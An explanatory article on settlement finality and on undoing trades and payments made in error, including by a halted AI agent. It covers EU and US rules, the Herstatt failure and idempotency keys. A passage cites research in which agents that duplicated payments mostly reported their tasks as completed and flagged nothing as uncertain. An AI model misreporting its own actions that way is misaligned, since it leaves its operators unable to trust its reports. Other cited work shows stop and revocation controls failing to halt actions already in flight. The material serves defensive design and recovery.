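# Undoing executed trades and payments after an automated error: cancellation, reversal and settlement finality

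## How trades and payments become final

An operator can halt a malfunctioning trading or payment program within seconds, but that does not undo the share purchases or payments it has already made. Those transactions generally bind the operator just as if an employee had entered them by hand, and undoing them is a separate process with its own rules, deadlines and costs. The process is much the same for a conventional trading algorithm as for an AI agent, a program built on a language model that places orders or pays bills on someone's behalf.

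How much the operator can still do depends on how far each transaction has progressed. A share trade becomes binding at *execution*, when a buy order and a sell order match. It ends with *settlement*, the exchange of money and securities that discharges the obligation. A bank payment also ends in settlement, when the funds move. *Settlement finality* is the legally defined point after which nobody can revoke a transfer within the system that carried it, even if one of the parties becomes insolvent. An operator may be able to undo a transaction before that point, but afterwards has to recover its value some other way.

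### A share trade and a bank payment, step by step

Suppose an investment firm's agent sends an order to a US stock exchange to buy 1,000 shares. Until the exchange's computers match it with a sell order, it is only an offer, and the firm can withdraw it. After the match, the trade binds both sides at the matched price, although neither side has paid or delivered anything yet.

Clearing then establishes who owes what to whom. In most share markets, a clearing house called a central counterparty takes over the trade at this stage. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so the contract between two brokers is replaced by two contracts, each between one broker and the clearing house. This protects each broker if the other fails before settlement, but it makes the trade harder to undo. The original seller is no longer a party to the contract, and the firm's broker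 now owes the money to a clearing house that made no mistake and has no profit to return.

The clearing house protects itself by collecting margin, which is cash or securities that its members deposit against possible losses. *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, the international standards issued by CPMI (a committee of central banks) and IOSCO (the worldwide association of securities regulators), calls for enough initial margin to cover future exposure with at least 99 percent confidence, and for further collections at least daily as prices move. The owner of an unwanted position can therefore have to keep providing margin while disputing the trade.

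Clearing also involves netting. Over a day the firm's broker might buy 10,000 of the same shares for various customers and sell 7,000. It then receives the net 3,000 instead of collecting 10,000 and delivering 7,000. The EU's law on settlement finality, *Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), defines netting as the conversion of claims and obligations into "one net claim or one net obligation". If the agent's 1,000 shares were among the 10,000 bought, they can no longer be sent back separately. Removing that trade after netting would reduce the broker's figure to 2,000, and another member's figure would also have to change by 1,000 to keep the clearing house's books balanced. That member may already have borrowed shares or raised cash to meet its original obligation.

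Trades in the United States have settled on the next business day since May 2024. The EU still allows two days, but in October 2026 its securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), said in *One year to go for T+1 settlement* that the change to one day was a year away. The shares move by book entry at a central securities depository, the institution that records who holds what, and the cash moves between banks. Because neither side wants to hand over its half and then wait, settlement systems link the two transfers, which is called delivery versus payment. Under the standards of CPMI and IOSCO, one half settles finally "if and only if" the other does. A shorter cycle leaves less time for either party to fail before settlement, but also less time to catch an error before the shares and cash move.

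Australia provides an example of the last step, settlement. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *2015/16 Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities*, the Australian exchange's settlement company completed share trades in a single netted batch each day. Its electronic register recorded the deliveries, and the related payments between banks went through RITS, the central bank's payment system. The rules set cut-off times for cancelling instructions, so an error that nobody had caught by the cut-off would go into the batch with everything else.

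A bank payment has fewer stages. The agent instructs the firm's bank to pay a supplier $20,000. The bank checks the balance, debits the firm's account and sends an order into a payment system. If the supplier uses a different bank, the two banks must also settle with each other, commonly through accounts they hold at the central bank. Some systems settle each payment in real time, while others collect payments over several hours and settle only the net amounts. The Reserve Bank of Australia explains that a payment in its settlement system, RITS, is final and irrevocable when the system simultaneously debits the paying bank's account and credits the receiving bank's. The supplier's bank then credits the supplier.

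The best time to stop a payment is therefore at the start, while the instruction is still inside the firm's own bank. A payment dated for tomorrow or waiting for a second approval has not entered any interbank system. US wire transfers and blockchain transfers also have a point of no return. A statute sets it for wire transfers, and the network's consensus procedure sets it for blockchain transfers.

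### Four ways of undoing a transaction

People speak loosely of "reversing" a trade or a payment, and the word covers at least four different things.

In a *cancellation*, which traders call busting, an exchange or regulator declares an executed trade void. A *return transfer* leaves the original transaction in place and sends the value back in a new one, as when the recipient of a mistaken payment repays the same sum. *Compensation* also leaves the original in place, and someone else, such as a broker, software vendor or insurer, covers the losing party's loss. An *offsetting trade* closes an unwanted position with a new trade in the opposite direction at the current market price.

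Suppose a share normally trades at $50. The firm's agent buys 1,000 shares at $60 because of a faulty price limit. The seller is a dealer that does not own the shares, so it immediately buys 1,000 elsewhere at $52 to deliver them. The price then returns to $50. The firm has committed $60,000 to shares worth $50,000, and the dealer has made $8,000. The table gives each party's gain or loss, valuing the shares at $50 and ignoring fees.

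| Outcome | The firm | The dealer | The firm's software vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade stands and nobody acts | −$10,000 | +$8,000 | 0 |
| The exchange cancels the trade | 0 | −$2,000 | 0 |
| The dealer agrees to a return transfer | 0 | −$2,000 | 0 |
| The vendor compensates the firm | 0 | +$8,000 | −$10,000 |
| The firm sells the shares at $49.50 | −$10,500 | +$8,000 | 0 |

Cancelling the trade protects the firm but harms a dealer that did nothing wrong. The dealer bought shares at $52 to honour a sale that has since been cancelled, and it now holds them at a loss. Anyone else who traded in reliance on the erroneous trade is in the same position, which is the main objection to cancelling trades freely.

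A return transfer has the same financial result, but only if the dealer cooperates or a court compels it to. If the dealer refuses or has gone bankrupt in the meantime, the firm bears the $10,000 loss. Compensation costs the dealer nothing, but the firm needs a contract, a policy or a legal claim that requires someone else to pay.

The firm can make the offsetting trade without anyone's permission. This is usually the quickest of the four options and it fixes the size of the loss, so firms often choose it. But selling in a hurry pushes the price down. Here that costs the firm 50 cents a share, or $500, and the cost can be far higher on a position that is large relative to the market. The trade can also conflict with a request for cancellation. If the firm sells its 1,000 shares and the exchange then cancels the original purchase, the firm has sold shares it never bought and must buy them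 in the market.

Payments have no equivalent. If an agent sends $20,000 to the wrong company, the firm has no position to sell and can only seek a return transfer or compensation.

### Why payment systems need finality

Banks make most of their payments with money that has recently come in. Suppose Bank A receives $10 million from Bank B at ten o'clock and passes it to Bank C five minutes later, and Bank C uses it to pay Bank D. If Bank B can take its payment back until the next morning, Bank A has in effect lent Bank B $10 million overnight without agreeing to. Bank A can protect itself by waiting to pay Bank C until Bank B can no longer take the money back, but that also delays Bank C's payment to Bank D.

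On 26 June 1974 the West German authorities withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, then the country's 35th biggest bank, after heavy losses in currency trading. According to Central Banking's *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk*, they acted at 3.30pm Frankfurt time, when German markets had closed and New York's were open. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day and never received the dollars they were due in New York. Bankers still use the term Herstatt risk for the exposure that arises when one side of a currency trade has paid and the other has not.

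*BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) uses Bank of England files to describe what happened in New York after the failure. Banks there at first held back outgoing payments until the relevant accounts were sufficiently in credit, which nearly froze the city's clearing process. On two or three consecutive days, clearing ran until one in the morning. On 1 July the New York Clearing House tried to get money moving again by letting banks recall a payment on the morning of the next business day, so international payments through New York were not final until the day after their release.

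Banks hardly used the new right, but its effects spread. Charles Coombs of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told other central bankers in early July that there were two or three recalls a day, all involving small banks. Some continental banks, however, began sending sterling payments to London that they could withdraw if the matching dollars failed to arrive, and the London clearing banks refused to accept them. On 16 July Sir John Prideaux, who chaired the clearing banks' committee, asked New York to restore payments "without any conditions concerning the right of recall". The Dutch bankers' association sent a similar telex a week later. Schroders, a London merchant bank, told the Bank of England that it now took half a day to raise six-month deposits, which used to take five minutes. Charterhouse Japhet, another merchant bank, reported that several overseas banks wanted cover from it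 until they had received their side of a trade.

Norman's files don't show how much of the damage came from the recall rule and how much from alarm at Herstatt's failure. The two events were only five days apart, and Schroders blamed Herstatt. Still, the London and Dutch bankers complained specifically about the recall arrangements, and the refusal of conditional sterling payments is hard to explain without them. Banks almost never used their right to reverse payments, but its existence was enough to make other banks treat incoming money as provisional. A general "undo" period for payments could have the same effect, however sensible it looks after an automated error.

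Finality does not prevent every such freeze in payments, because it settles the status of a payment only once the payment has gone through and cannot make a nervous bank send one. In October 2008, CHAPS, Britain's main system for large sterling transfers, already settled payments individually and with finality. Norman notes that banks still delayed payments in CHAPS in the days before the government rescued Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS.

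The official response to Herstatt took decades and is still unfinished. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, and central banks later promoted real-time settlement and "payment versus payment", in which each half of a currency trade settles only if the other does. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026), a study in the Bank for International Settlements' quarterly review, sorted the currency settlements of April 2025 by method. Payment versus payment covered just over $5 trillion a day, or 36% of the total. Another $7.6 trillion a day went through methods that reduce the risk without removing it. The remaining $1.4 trillion or more a day was exposed to much the same risk that Herstatt's counterparties had faced.

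### The zero-hour rule

Herstatt's counterparties lost payments they had not yet received, but an older doctrine of insolvency law also put completed payments at risk. Under the "zero-hour" rule, which several countries once applied, a court's insolvency order took effect from the start of the day it was made. If a court wound up a bank at four in the afternoon, the bank was legally insolvent from the previous midnight. A liquidator could then challenge the payments the bank had made that morning and demand the money back, even from recipients who had already passed it on.

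In a system that settles net amounts, the damage would have spread beyond those recipients. If the failed bank's payments are removed from the calculation, every other member's net amount could be wrong, and a bank that expected to receive money may owe some instead.

The Reserve Bank of Australia explains that Australian law treats a transaction that settles in an approved system on the day of a participant's winding-up as if the winding-up had begun the next day. Nobody can therefore unwind that day's settled transactions merely because one participant failed.

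The EU Directive reaches a similar result by fixing when insolvency proceedings open. In the current consolidated text, dated 8 April 2024, they open at the moment the court or other authority hands down its decision (Article 6), and they have no retroactive effect on a participant's rights and obligations in the system (Article 7). Under Article 3, a transfer order that entered the system before that moment binds third parties, including the liquidator. An order that enters later can also bind them if the system carries it out within the same business day and the operator can prove that it neither knew nor should have known of the proceedings when the order became irrevocable. The same article forbids unwinding a netting under any law on setting aside earlier transactions. The European Commission's review of the Directive, reproduced by EU Monitor, describes the method as disapplying certain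 national insolvency rules.

### Principle 8 and the Directive's moments

The international standard on finality is Principle 8 of the CPMI and IOSCO principles. Under this principle, every payment system, securities settlement system and clearing house should provide "clear and certain final settlement" by the end of the value date, the day on which the transfer is due to take effect. Where necessary or preferable, they should provide it during the day or in real time. The operator's rules should define the point at which settlement is final and the point after which a participant can no longer revoke an unsettled transfer.

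The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) defines final settlement as the "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" of an asset or the discharge of an obligation. A transfer can become impossible to withdraw well before then, while the assets are still in the sender's account, so anyone trying to stop an error may have to act well before final settlement.

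Principle 8 is a standard for operators and their supervisors, and it binds a liquidator or a court only if domestic law backs it. In the EU, the Directive provides that law. It distinguishes the moment of *entry*, when a transfer order comes under the system's protection against insolvency, from the moment of *irrevocability*, when nobody can withdraw the order. It leaves both moments to each system's rules. The Directive does not define the moment of *finality*, when the transfer is complete.

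In a hypothetical securities system, an instruction enters when the system validates it, becomes irrevocable when it matches the other side's instruction, and becomes final when the depository books the transfer. The agent sells bonds by mistake. The system validates the firm's delivery instruction at 18:00 on Monday and matches it with the buyer's at 18:20, and the depository moves the bonds at 10:00 on Tuesday. If the firm notices at 18:10, its bank can withdraw the instruction. From 18:20, neither the bank nor a liquidator of the bank can withdraw it, even though the bonds have not yet moved. Once the bonds are in the buyer's account on Tuesday, only a new transfer can return them.

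Under Article 5 of the Directive, an order may not be revoked "by a participant in a system, nor by a ..." after the moment set by the system. The firm whose agent made the mistake is normally a third party, since the participants are mostly banks, investment firms and clearing houses. A 2024 amendment added payment institutions and electronic money institutions, for payment systems only. The article was written with failing banks in mind, but it contains no exception for error, so it also applies to mistaken orders.

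The deadline for withdrawing an instruction is thus in the rulebook of a system to which the firm does not belong. Under Article 10, an institution must, on request, tell anyone with a legitimate interest which systems it participates in and give information about their main rules. It makes sense to request this before an agent goes live. The rules for securities are a little more transparent. *Article 39 Settlement finality*, which Better Regulation reproduces from the EU's regulation on depositories, obliges each depository to define when transfer orders enter the system and when they become irrevocable, and to disclose its rules on the finality of transfers.

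The Directive's protection covers only systems that a member state has designated and notified to ESMA, ordinarily with at least three participants. A payment between two customers of the same bank may be recorded only on that bank's books. Whether the bank can reverse the entry then depends on its contracts and general payments law.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace the Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission says that countries have transposed the Directive differently and disagree about exactly when transfer orders become irrevocable, which causes problems when a transaction crosses several systems. The Commission's own evidence for change is not overwhelming. Its 2023 review found that the Directive worked well and needed no major overhaul, and some respondents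 to a 2025 consultation said much the same, though others wanted the inconsistencies removed.

The proposed text would add the missing definition of when settlement is final, which is when the parties have discharged their obligations unconditionally and irrevocably. Each system's rules would have to specify when that happens. The European Commission considered imposing the same moment on every type of system but decided against it, because it judged that this would make systems less efficient and be costly to apply to distributed ledgers, the shared databases on which blockchains run.

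None of this was law in autumn 2026. Amendments from members of the European Parliament appeared in August (MLex, *EU settlement-finality overhaul amendments unveiled by European Parliament*, 2026). National governments agreed their position on the wider package on 9 October (Council of the EU, *Savings and investments union*, 2026) and were then to negotiate with the Parliament (The Brussels Times, *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, 2026). The Directive applies until the EU adopts a replacement.

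### Finality and the claim for restitution

In law, a transfer can be final even if the recipient has no right to keep what was transferred. Under the thirteenth recital of the Directive, adopted in 1998, nothing in the Directive should prevent a participant or third party from claiming recovery or restitution arising from the underlying transaction, "e.g. in case of fraud or technical error", as long as the claim does not lead to the unwinding of a netting or the revocation of the transfer order in the system. The European Commission kept this passage almost unchanged in its proposed regulation.

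Restitution is a legal claim against a person who was enriched by mistake. Suppose the agent misplaces a decimal point and pays a supplier €50,000 on an invoice for €5,000. Once the payment is final, neither the firm nor its bank can have the payment system take the €50,000 back. The supplier's bank and anyone it pays next can rely on the money. The firm may still have a restitution claim against the supplier for the extra €45,000. If the claim succeeds, the supplier pays by a new transfer, and the original payment stays on the books.

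This compromise puts the risk on the firm, which has to find the recipient and, if the recipient will not pay voluntarily, go to court. An insolvent recipient may return only a fraction of the sum or nothing. Whether the firm can claim restitution, and within what limits, depends on the national law that governs the case. The recital does not create the claim, because recitals explain a law's purpose and this one preserves only the rights that a claimant "may have in law".

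With shares, it is harder to identify whom to claim against. In the earlier example, the dealer made $8,000 from the agent's error, but once the central counterparty has become a party to the trade, the dealer has no contract with the firm or its broker. The central counterparty has a contract with the broker but made nothing from the error, because it passed the $60,000 on to the dealer's side of the trade as part of a net sum. The Directive does not resolve whether the firm can recover directly from the dealer. For a mistaken share purchase, cancellation by the exchange before the trade is netted is therefore much more useful than a lawsuit after settlement.

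## After halting the agent: what is still pending and what has been executed

Before choosing how to undo a halted agent's transactions, the operator needs a full list of them and needs to know which have executed and which still could. These two questions require different evidence. If a payment went through but the reply was lost, no more money can leave, but the payment is missing from the agent's records. An order waiting at an exchange may be fully recorded and still execute a minute after the halt.

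### An agent halted at 9:35 a.m.

In an invented case, an individual's AI agent can use a brokerage account, a bank account, a card, a cryptocurrency wallet and an account with a payment provider (a company that carries out payments for its customers). One morning the owner notices strange purchases and halts the agent at 9:35 New York time, five minutes after the US stock market opens. By then the agent has done six things.

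| Item | What the agent did | Where the owner can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Bought 10,000 shares of one company at $45 at 9:10, before the open, when the last price was $40 | Broker's trade record |
| (b) | Bought 50,000 shares of another company at $20.40 after the open, when the last price was $20 | Broker's trade record |
| (c) | Wired $250,000 to the wrong payee | Bank's record of outgoing wires |
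| (d) | Paid $1,200 by card for a non-refundable hotel booking | Card issuer and hotel |
| (e) | Sent 40,000 stablecoin units to a wrong address | The public blockchain |
| (f) | Sent a $9,000 payment, which timed out without a reply | Not yet known |

Relative to the last price, the agent overpaid by $50,000 on (a) and $20,000 on (b). The price in (b) was within the price bands, which are moving limits on the price at which a US-listed stock may trade during normal hours. The stablecoin in (e) is a blockchain token meant to stay worth one dollar.

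Items (a) to (e) have certainly happened. Item (f) is an in-flight transaction, which the agent had sent before the owner stopped it and whose outcome is unknown. Some remedies have short time limits, so the owner should start on items (a) to (e) without waiting for the outcome of (f).

The list of pending and executed transactions should come from the broker, the bank and the other institutions, because the agent's own account is poor evidence. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent language models as agents using simulated services, with faults such as lost replies that could lead an agent to repeat an action. In 90% of the main experiment's runs that produced a duplicate, the agent finally reported the task as completed. In 80% of those runs, it also listed no action as uncertain.

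### Whether anything more can execute

A stop button acts on the agent's own program and may not stop a request that the program has already passed on. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used frameworks for building agents. Each had at least one configuration in which an action took effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. Often the action was running on a separate thread that the cancellation did not interrupt.

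Cancelling work that the agent has delegated is no more certain. A2A is a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another. According to *Airlock* (2026), under its specification an agent attempts to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed", and an operator has to cancel tasks one by one.

Withdrawing the agent's access blocks new requests but may not stop those already authorised. Santos-Grueiro (2026) demonstrated this in *When Does Authorization End?* using Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs. He paused a request just after a server had authorised it, deleted the permission and waited until every server had applied the deletion. The request still went through because the server had checked the permission before the deletion and did not check it again.

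*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) allows three answers to whether an agent's authority is exhausted: yes, no and indeterminate. In the paper's example, an operator receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the agent's access token and sees the agent's process exit. But a message the agent sent earlier is still in a queue, and a remote program can act on it. Under the paper's rules, if evidence is missing, the answer remains indeterminate however long the operator has waited.

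Open orders call for the same caution because they can still execute after the halt. Suppose an agent has placed an order to buy 1,000 shares and 600 have matched when it is halted. The other 400 stay at the exchange and can match at any moment, even while the owner's cancellation request is on its way. The owner can be sure how many shares the agent bought only when the broker passes on the exchange's confirmation of how many it cancelled. The owner should also look for orders that remain valid on later days and for conditional orders, such as an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level. At a bank or payment provider, the equivalents are scheduled payments, recurring payments and payments awaiting review.

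### Accounting for every payment

With the right design, an operator who halts an agent can tell for certain what is still pending and what has been executed, at least for payments. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions. In its example, a travel business has agents handle its bookings. One agent asks to pay a hotel $200, no reply arrives in time, and the business pauses the agent. The payment may still be pending at the provider, or it may already have gone through.

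In their design the agents never hold the credentials for the provider. They send requests to a trusted payment service, which alone can instruct the provider, and which handles a defined group of payments in four steps:

1. *Record before granting authority.* The service enters each payment in a durable journal before the payment receives any authority to execute. A crash can then leave an entry without authority, but never authority without an entry.
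2. *Close admission.* At the halt, the service stops accepting new entries and granting new authority. It handles recording, granting and closing strictly one after another, so no payment can slip in halfway. Payments that already have authority keep it.
3. *Discharge what is outstanding.* For each entry, the service establishes that it can no longer cause a payment, either because the payment has completed or because the provider has irrevocably cancelled it. A timeout, a stopped agent or a mere request to cancel is not enough.
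4. *Reconcile.* The service obtains a final and truthful outcome for every entry.

They prove that once admission is closed, the journal no longer changes and contains every payment that has happened or can still happen. If no entry has any authority left, no further payment can occur. If the reported outcomes are also accurate, the payments that occurred are exactly those reported as paid.

The proof uses three sets: J, the payments entered in the journal; R, the payments that can still execute; and E, the payments that have executed. All three start empty, and every permitted step keeps R and E inside J. Granting authority adds a payment to R only if it is already in J, executing it moves it from R to E, and cancelling it removes it from R. Closing admission fixes J and stops additions to R. After that, once R is empty, E can't grow, because payments enter E only from R. Nandi and colleagues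 checked the argument in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The hotel payment shows why discharge and reconciliation are separate steps. If the provider pays the hotel after admission has closed and the reply gets lost, R is empty and no more money can leave. But the business still can't close its books, because its journal lists the payment as unresolved until someone gets the outcome from the provider.

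Two counterexamples show what happens when a condition is missing. In the first, the service records a payment, grants it authority and closes admission, but the payment executes afterward. In the second, a payment goes out by a route that bypasses the service. The journal stays the same, so inspecting it cannot reveal the extra payment. In a small simulation of such a bypass, the service's readings were identical in two runs, although $2 had moved in one and $3 in the other.

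The main limit of the approach is that every route that can produce a payment, including spare credentials and human operators, must pass through the trusted service. The owner in the invented case has no such service. The agent had five separate accounts to spend from, so the owner has to shut it out of each one and check each institution's records. The model also assumes one payment per entry and leaves out partial payments and refunds. A share order that fills in several parts would need a more detailed version.

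Nandi and colleagues also built a working service and tested it against a simulated provider, using 864 generated sequences of events, many with lost replies or work abandoned before sending. The service resolved 768 and correctly left 96 open because authority was still outstanding. In another test, scripted agents that retried their requests or looked up the status stored in the service resolved none of their eight cases. Agents that triggered a fresh query to the provider resolved six of eight, and the other two were still pending at the provider. For an owner with an unexplained timeout, checking the provider's current record is therefore far more useful than rereading the agent's log.

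### Waiting for a final status

The provider may not have an outcome yet, and other records can be misleading until it does. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) tests decisions made under these conditions. A simulated merchant has to decide whether to ship an order, charge the customer again, refund the money, wait or take some other step. It relies on the ledger, the order system, the bank feed and a copy of the payment processor's records, which all receive messages that may be late, lost, duplicated or out of order. The merchant can also make an authoritative status query, which returns the true outcome of a charge once there is one and "unknown" before that.

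In one type of case, the merchant submits a charge at second 10, and the agent takes over at second 120, when every system shows the charge as unfinished. The agent must ship the order by second 600. If it charges again under a new reference, the customer pays twice. The original charge succeeds at second 300, but the confirmations to the processor's copy and the order system get lost, and the bank feed shows the money only at second 360. The authoritative query returns "settled" from second 300, so an agent that waits and queries again can ship on time.

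The benchmark has 321 tasks, including 45 pairs in which both tasks look identical when the agent has to decide. The four systems show the same things, and the authoritative query returns "unknown" in both. Later the charge succeeds in one task and fails permanently in the other. Sharma ran nine fixed policies on every task five times, with different message faults each time, for 14,445 graded runs. The table compares three of these policies. The losses are average shortfalls per case against a reference policy that was given the outcome and timing of each charge in advance.

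| Policy | Right decision | Right in all five runs | Loss, all tasks | Loss, paired tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an authoritative status | 85.4% | 85.4% | $31.37 | $103.91 |
| Ship at the first sign of payment | 65.7% | 32.7% | $163.61 | $253.53 |
| Choose at random | 21.5% | 21.5% | $258.78 | $252.59 |

Shipping at the first sign of payment scored well on overall accuracy, behind only the waiting policy and the reference, because most charges succeed. On the paired tasks, however, it lost about as much as choosing at random.

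Waiting also loses money. When the charge in a pair eventually succeeded, the waiting policy lost $199.42 on average, compared with $113.07 for shipping early. When the charge failed, waiting lost $8.40 and shipping early lost $393.99. Waiting lost the most, $245.16 a case, when the outcome arrived after the shipping deadline.

Those amounts depend on assumed costs, but waiting for an authoritative status did better than every policy that didn't wait in all 45 cost settings Sharma tried. The test is less informative about cases where no reliable status query exists, because the winning policy ignored the conflicting records. Language models used the same strategy without being told to. On a smaller set of 86 runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash was right as often as the waiting policy (93.0%), but lost about twice as much money.

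If the owner of a halted agent resends a payment, or sells shares from an order that may not have matched, they take the same kind of risk as a seller who ships goods too early.

### How restoring an agent can pay an invoice twice

Restarting the agent is dangerous while any payment is unresolved. Many frameworks save the agent's state at intervals so that it can resume after a failure, but restoring an earlier state does not undo a payment the agent has already made. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the resulting double payment in *Safe to Resume?*. The user approved an invoice, the framework saved the agent's state, and the agent paid the invoice. A later step then failed before the next save. When the agent resumed, the saved state showed the invoice as approved but unpaid, so the agent paid it again.

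Recording the payment before making it doesn't solve the problem, because a failure between the two steps leaves an unpaid invoice marked as paid. When Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 test workflows between the action and its record, more than nine in ten went wrong, whichever step came first.

The usual way to prevent duplicate payments is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the sender attaches to a payment request. The provider stores the key with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored outcome instead of paying again.

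Checking whether a payment went through before resending it prevents a duplicate if the payment executed and only the reply was lost. If the original request is still on its way, resending may still cause a duplicate. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem without a known limit on the delay. Suppose a request has vanished. Any procedure that reliably gets the payment made must eventually resend it, say within ten minutes. If the request is instead delayed and will execute after twenty minutes, everything looks the same for the first ten, so the same procedure resends it and the payee receives two payments.

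In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, and in 56% when the request was still in flight. Waiting helped when the delay was short and known. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs. None of the 432 resends that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

A retried payment must carry its original key, the reference number that lets the bank recognize a repeat request, but a restored agent may not have it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe an agent that transfers $500, crashes and resumes from a state saved before the transfer. It generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and the recipient gets $1,000. In their experiment, all ten restored runs duplicated the action, compared with none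 of ten runs without a restore. Software outside the agent should therefore store the key or compute it from the payment itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time interval in which it occurs. A restart in a later interval would produce a new key, which could be avoided by using an invoice number instead of the time interval.

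Keys also expire. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, examines a payment system whose provider keeps keys for 24 hours. If the system can be down for up to 45 minutes, the oldest payment it might repeat is about an hour and a half old, well within the limit. But if an owner halts an agent on Friday and restarts it on Monday, the keys from Friday will have expired, and the provider would treat a repeated request as new.

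Some payment interfaces don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) identifies a checkout protocol that requires one in its ordinary web interface but makes it optional in the version for AI agents' tools.

### The $9,000 payment

In the invented case, the agent sent payment (f) at 9:33 to settle a genuine invoice, and its log contains the idempotency key. The owner keeps the agent stopped and looks up the payment at the provider at 9:38, but finds no record of it. Paying again could still settle the invoice twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a query can be accurate while an older request is still in flight, and that a provider's records can lag behind a payment it has already made.

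The owner does want the invoice paid. At 9:45, well before the key expires, they resend the request with the same key, payee and amount. The provider returns the original result, which shows that it paid the invoice once, at 9:41, six minutes after the halt. Item (f) needs no reversal and has caused the owner no loss. If the owner had used a new key, they would have paid the invoice twice, for a total of $18,000, and would now have to get $9,000 back from the payee.

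If the owner had not wanted the payment, resending it would have been a mistake even with the original key, because the second request would have made the payment if the first had never reached the provider. The owner should instead have asked the provider to cancel and waited for a final status of cancelled or paid. If a wanted payment was sent without a key, the owner should not resend it until the provider confirms that the first attempt can no longer go through, even if the invoice becomes overdue.

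## Asking an exchange to cancel trades

The most urgent of the invented agent's six transactions is item (a), the purchase of 10,000 shares at $45. It executed at 9:10 a.m., and a request to cancel it must reach the exchange within 30 minutes, by 9:40. The owner halted the agent at 9:35. US stock exchanges accept these requests only from their members, which are brokers and trading firms, so the owner has to get a broker to file one before the deadline.

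An exchange may void a *clearly erroneous* trade, meaning one priced too far from a reference price, usually the last sale before it. The Texas Stock Exchange (TXSE) told its members in *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) that its rule was in line with those of the other US exchanges, so Nasdaq's procedure is a fair guide to the rest.

### Filing a request

Under Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022), a member that sends an order by mistake, for itself or a customer, can ask for a review. It must file the request in writing within 30 minutes of the execution. Nasdaq's request page, *Clearly Erroneous Filing*, asks for the time of the trade, the stock's symbol, the number of shares, the price, whether the member bought or sold, and the factual basis for believing the trade is clearly erroneous.

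The broker may set an earlier deadline for its customers. Instinet's *Clearly Erroneous Transaction Policy* gives the broker's clients 20 minutes after execution to submit requests, and Instinet may decline later ones. With such a broker, the deadline for item (a) would have passed at 9:30, before the owner halted the agent, and the owner would need the broker to accept a late request.

Nasdaq allows extra time in two situations. If another exchange routed the order to Nasdaq, that exchange generally has 30 minutes from its own member's timely request to file with Nasdaq, but no later than 60 minutes after the trade. If an extreme trade happens outside normal hours (9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m.), Nasdaq may choose to accept a request up to 60 minutes after it. A trade is extreme if its price differed from the reference price by more than three times the usual threshold, or broke the stock's 52-week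 high or low.

A Nasdaq official then notifies the other side of the trade and can ask both parties for supporting information, which they must supply within 30 minutes. The official generally decides within 30 minutes of receiving the request, and no later than 9:30 a.m. the next trading day. If the trade is clearly erroneous, the official must declare it void.

Once Nasdaq has notified the other side, the broker can't withdraw the request without that side's agreement. Otherwise a buyer could file a request, watch the price for half an hour and keep the shares if they went up. Each member gets two unsuccessful requests a month for free and pays $250 for each one after that, with each stock counted as a separate request.

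Either side can appeal the decision, but the deadline is probably short. Under FINRA's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions*, which no longer applies, the losing party had 30 minutes from notice of the decision to appeal. A broker should look up the current deadline before the ruling.

### Trades away from an exchange

Many orders from individual investors never reach an exchange, because a dealer or a private trading system fills them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, handles those trades under its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*. The thresholds are the same as Nasdaq's, but brokers have no general right to request a review. Instead, a FINRA officer normally initiates it. A broker can still alert FINRA, but the officer decides whether to review the trade. The officer generally acts within 30 minutes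 of learning of the trade.

FINRA lets its members request a review if their own technology caused a trade outside the price bands. The member must certify that the fault was genuine. One paragraph of the rule prohibits appeals against FINRA's decision on such a request, but another allows them. No one can appeal a ruling that FINRA made jointly with the exchanges.

FINRA generally follows the exchanges when deciding whether to cancel off-exchange trades. If an exchange has cancelled trades, FINRA will usually cancel off-exchange trades made at about the same price and time. If several exchanges had related trades and one of them let its trades stand, FINRA will let the off-exchange trades stand too. Some private venues also run their own reviews. CODA Markets' *Clearly Erroneous Trade Policy* gives subscribers 30 minutes from execution to ask for one. The owner should first ask the broker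 where the trade executed, because that determines who can cancel it.

### The thresholds

The table shows how far a trade's price must be from the reference price for the trade to count as clearly erroneous. Since 2022, the figures for normal trading hours have applied only to securities without price bands.

| Reference price or event | Normal hours | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
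| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |
| Leveraged funds | Not applicable | Normal-hours figure times the fund's leverage |

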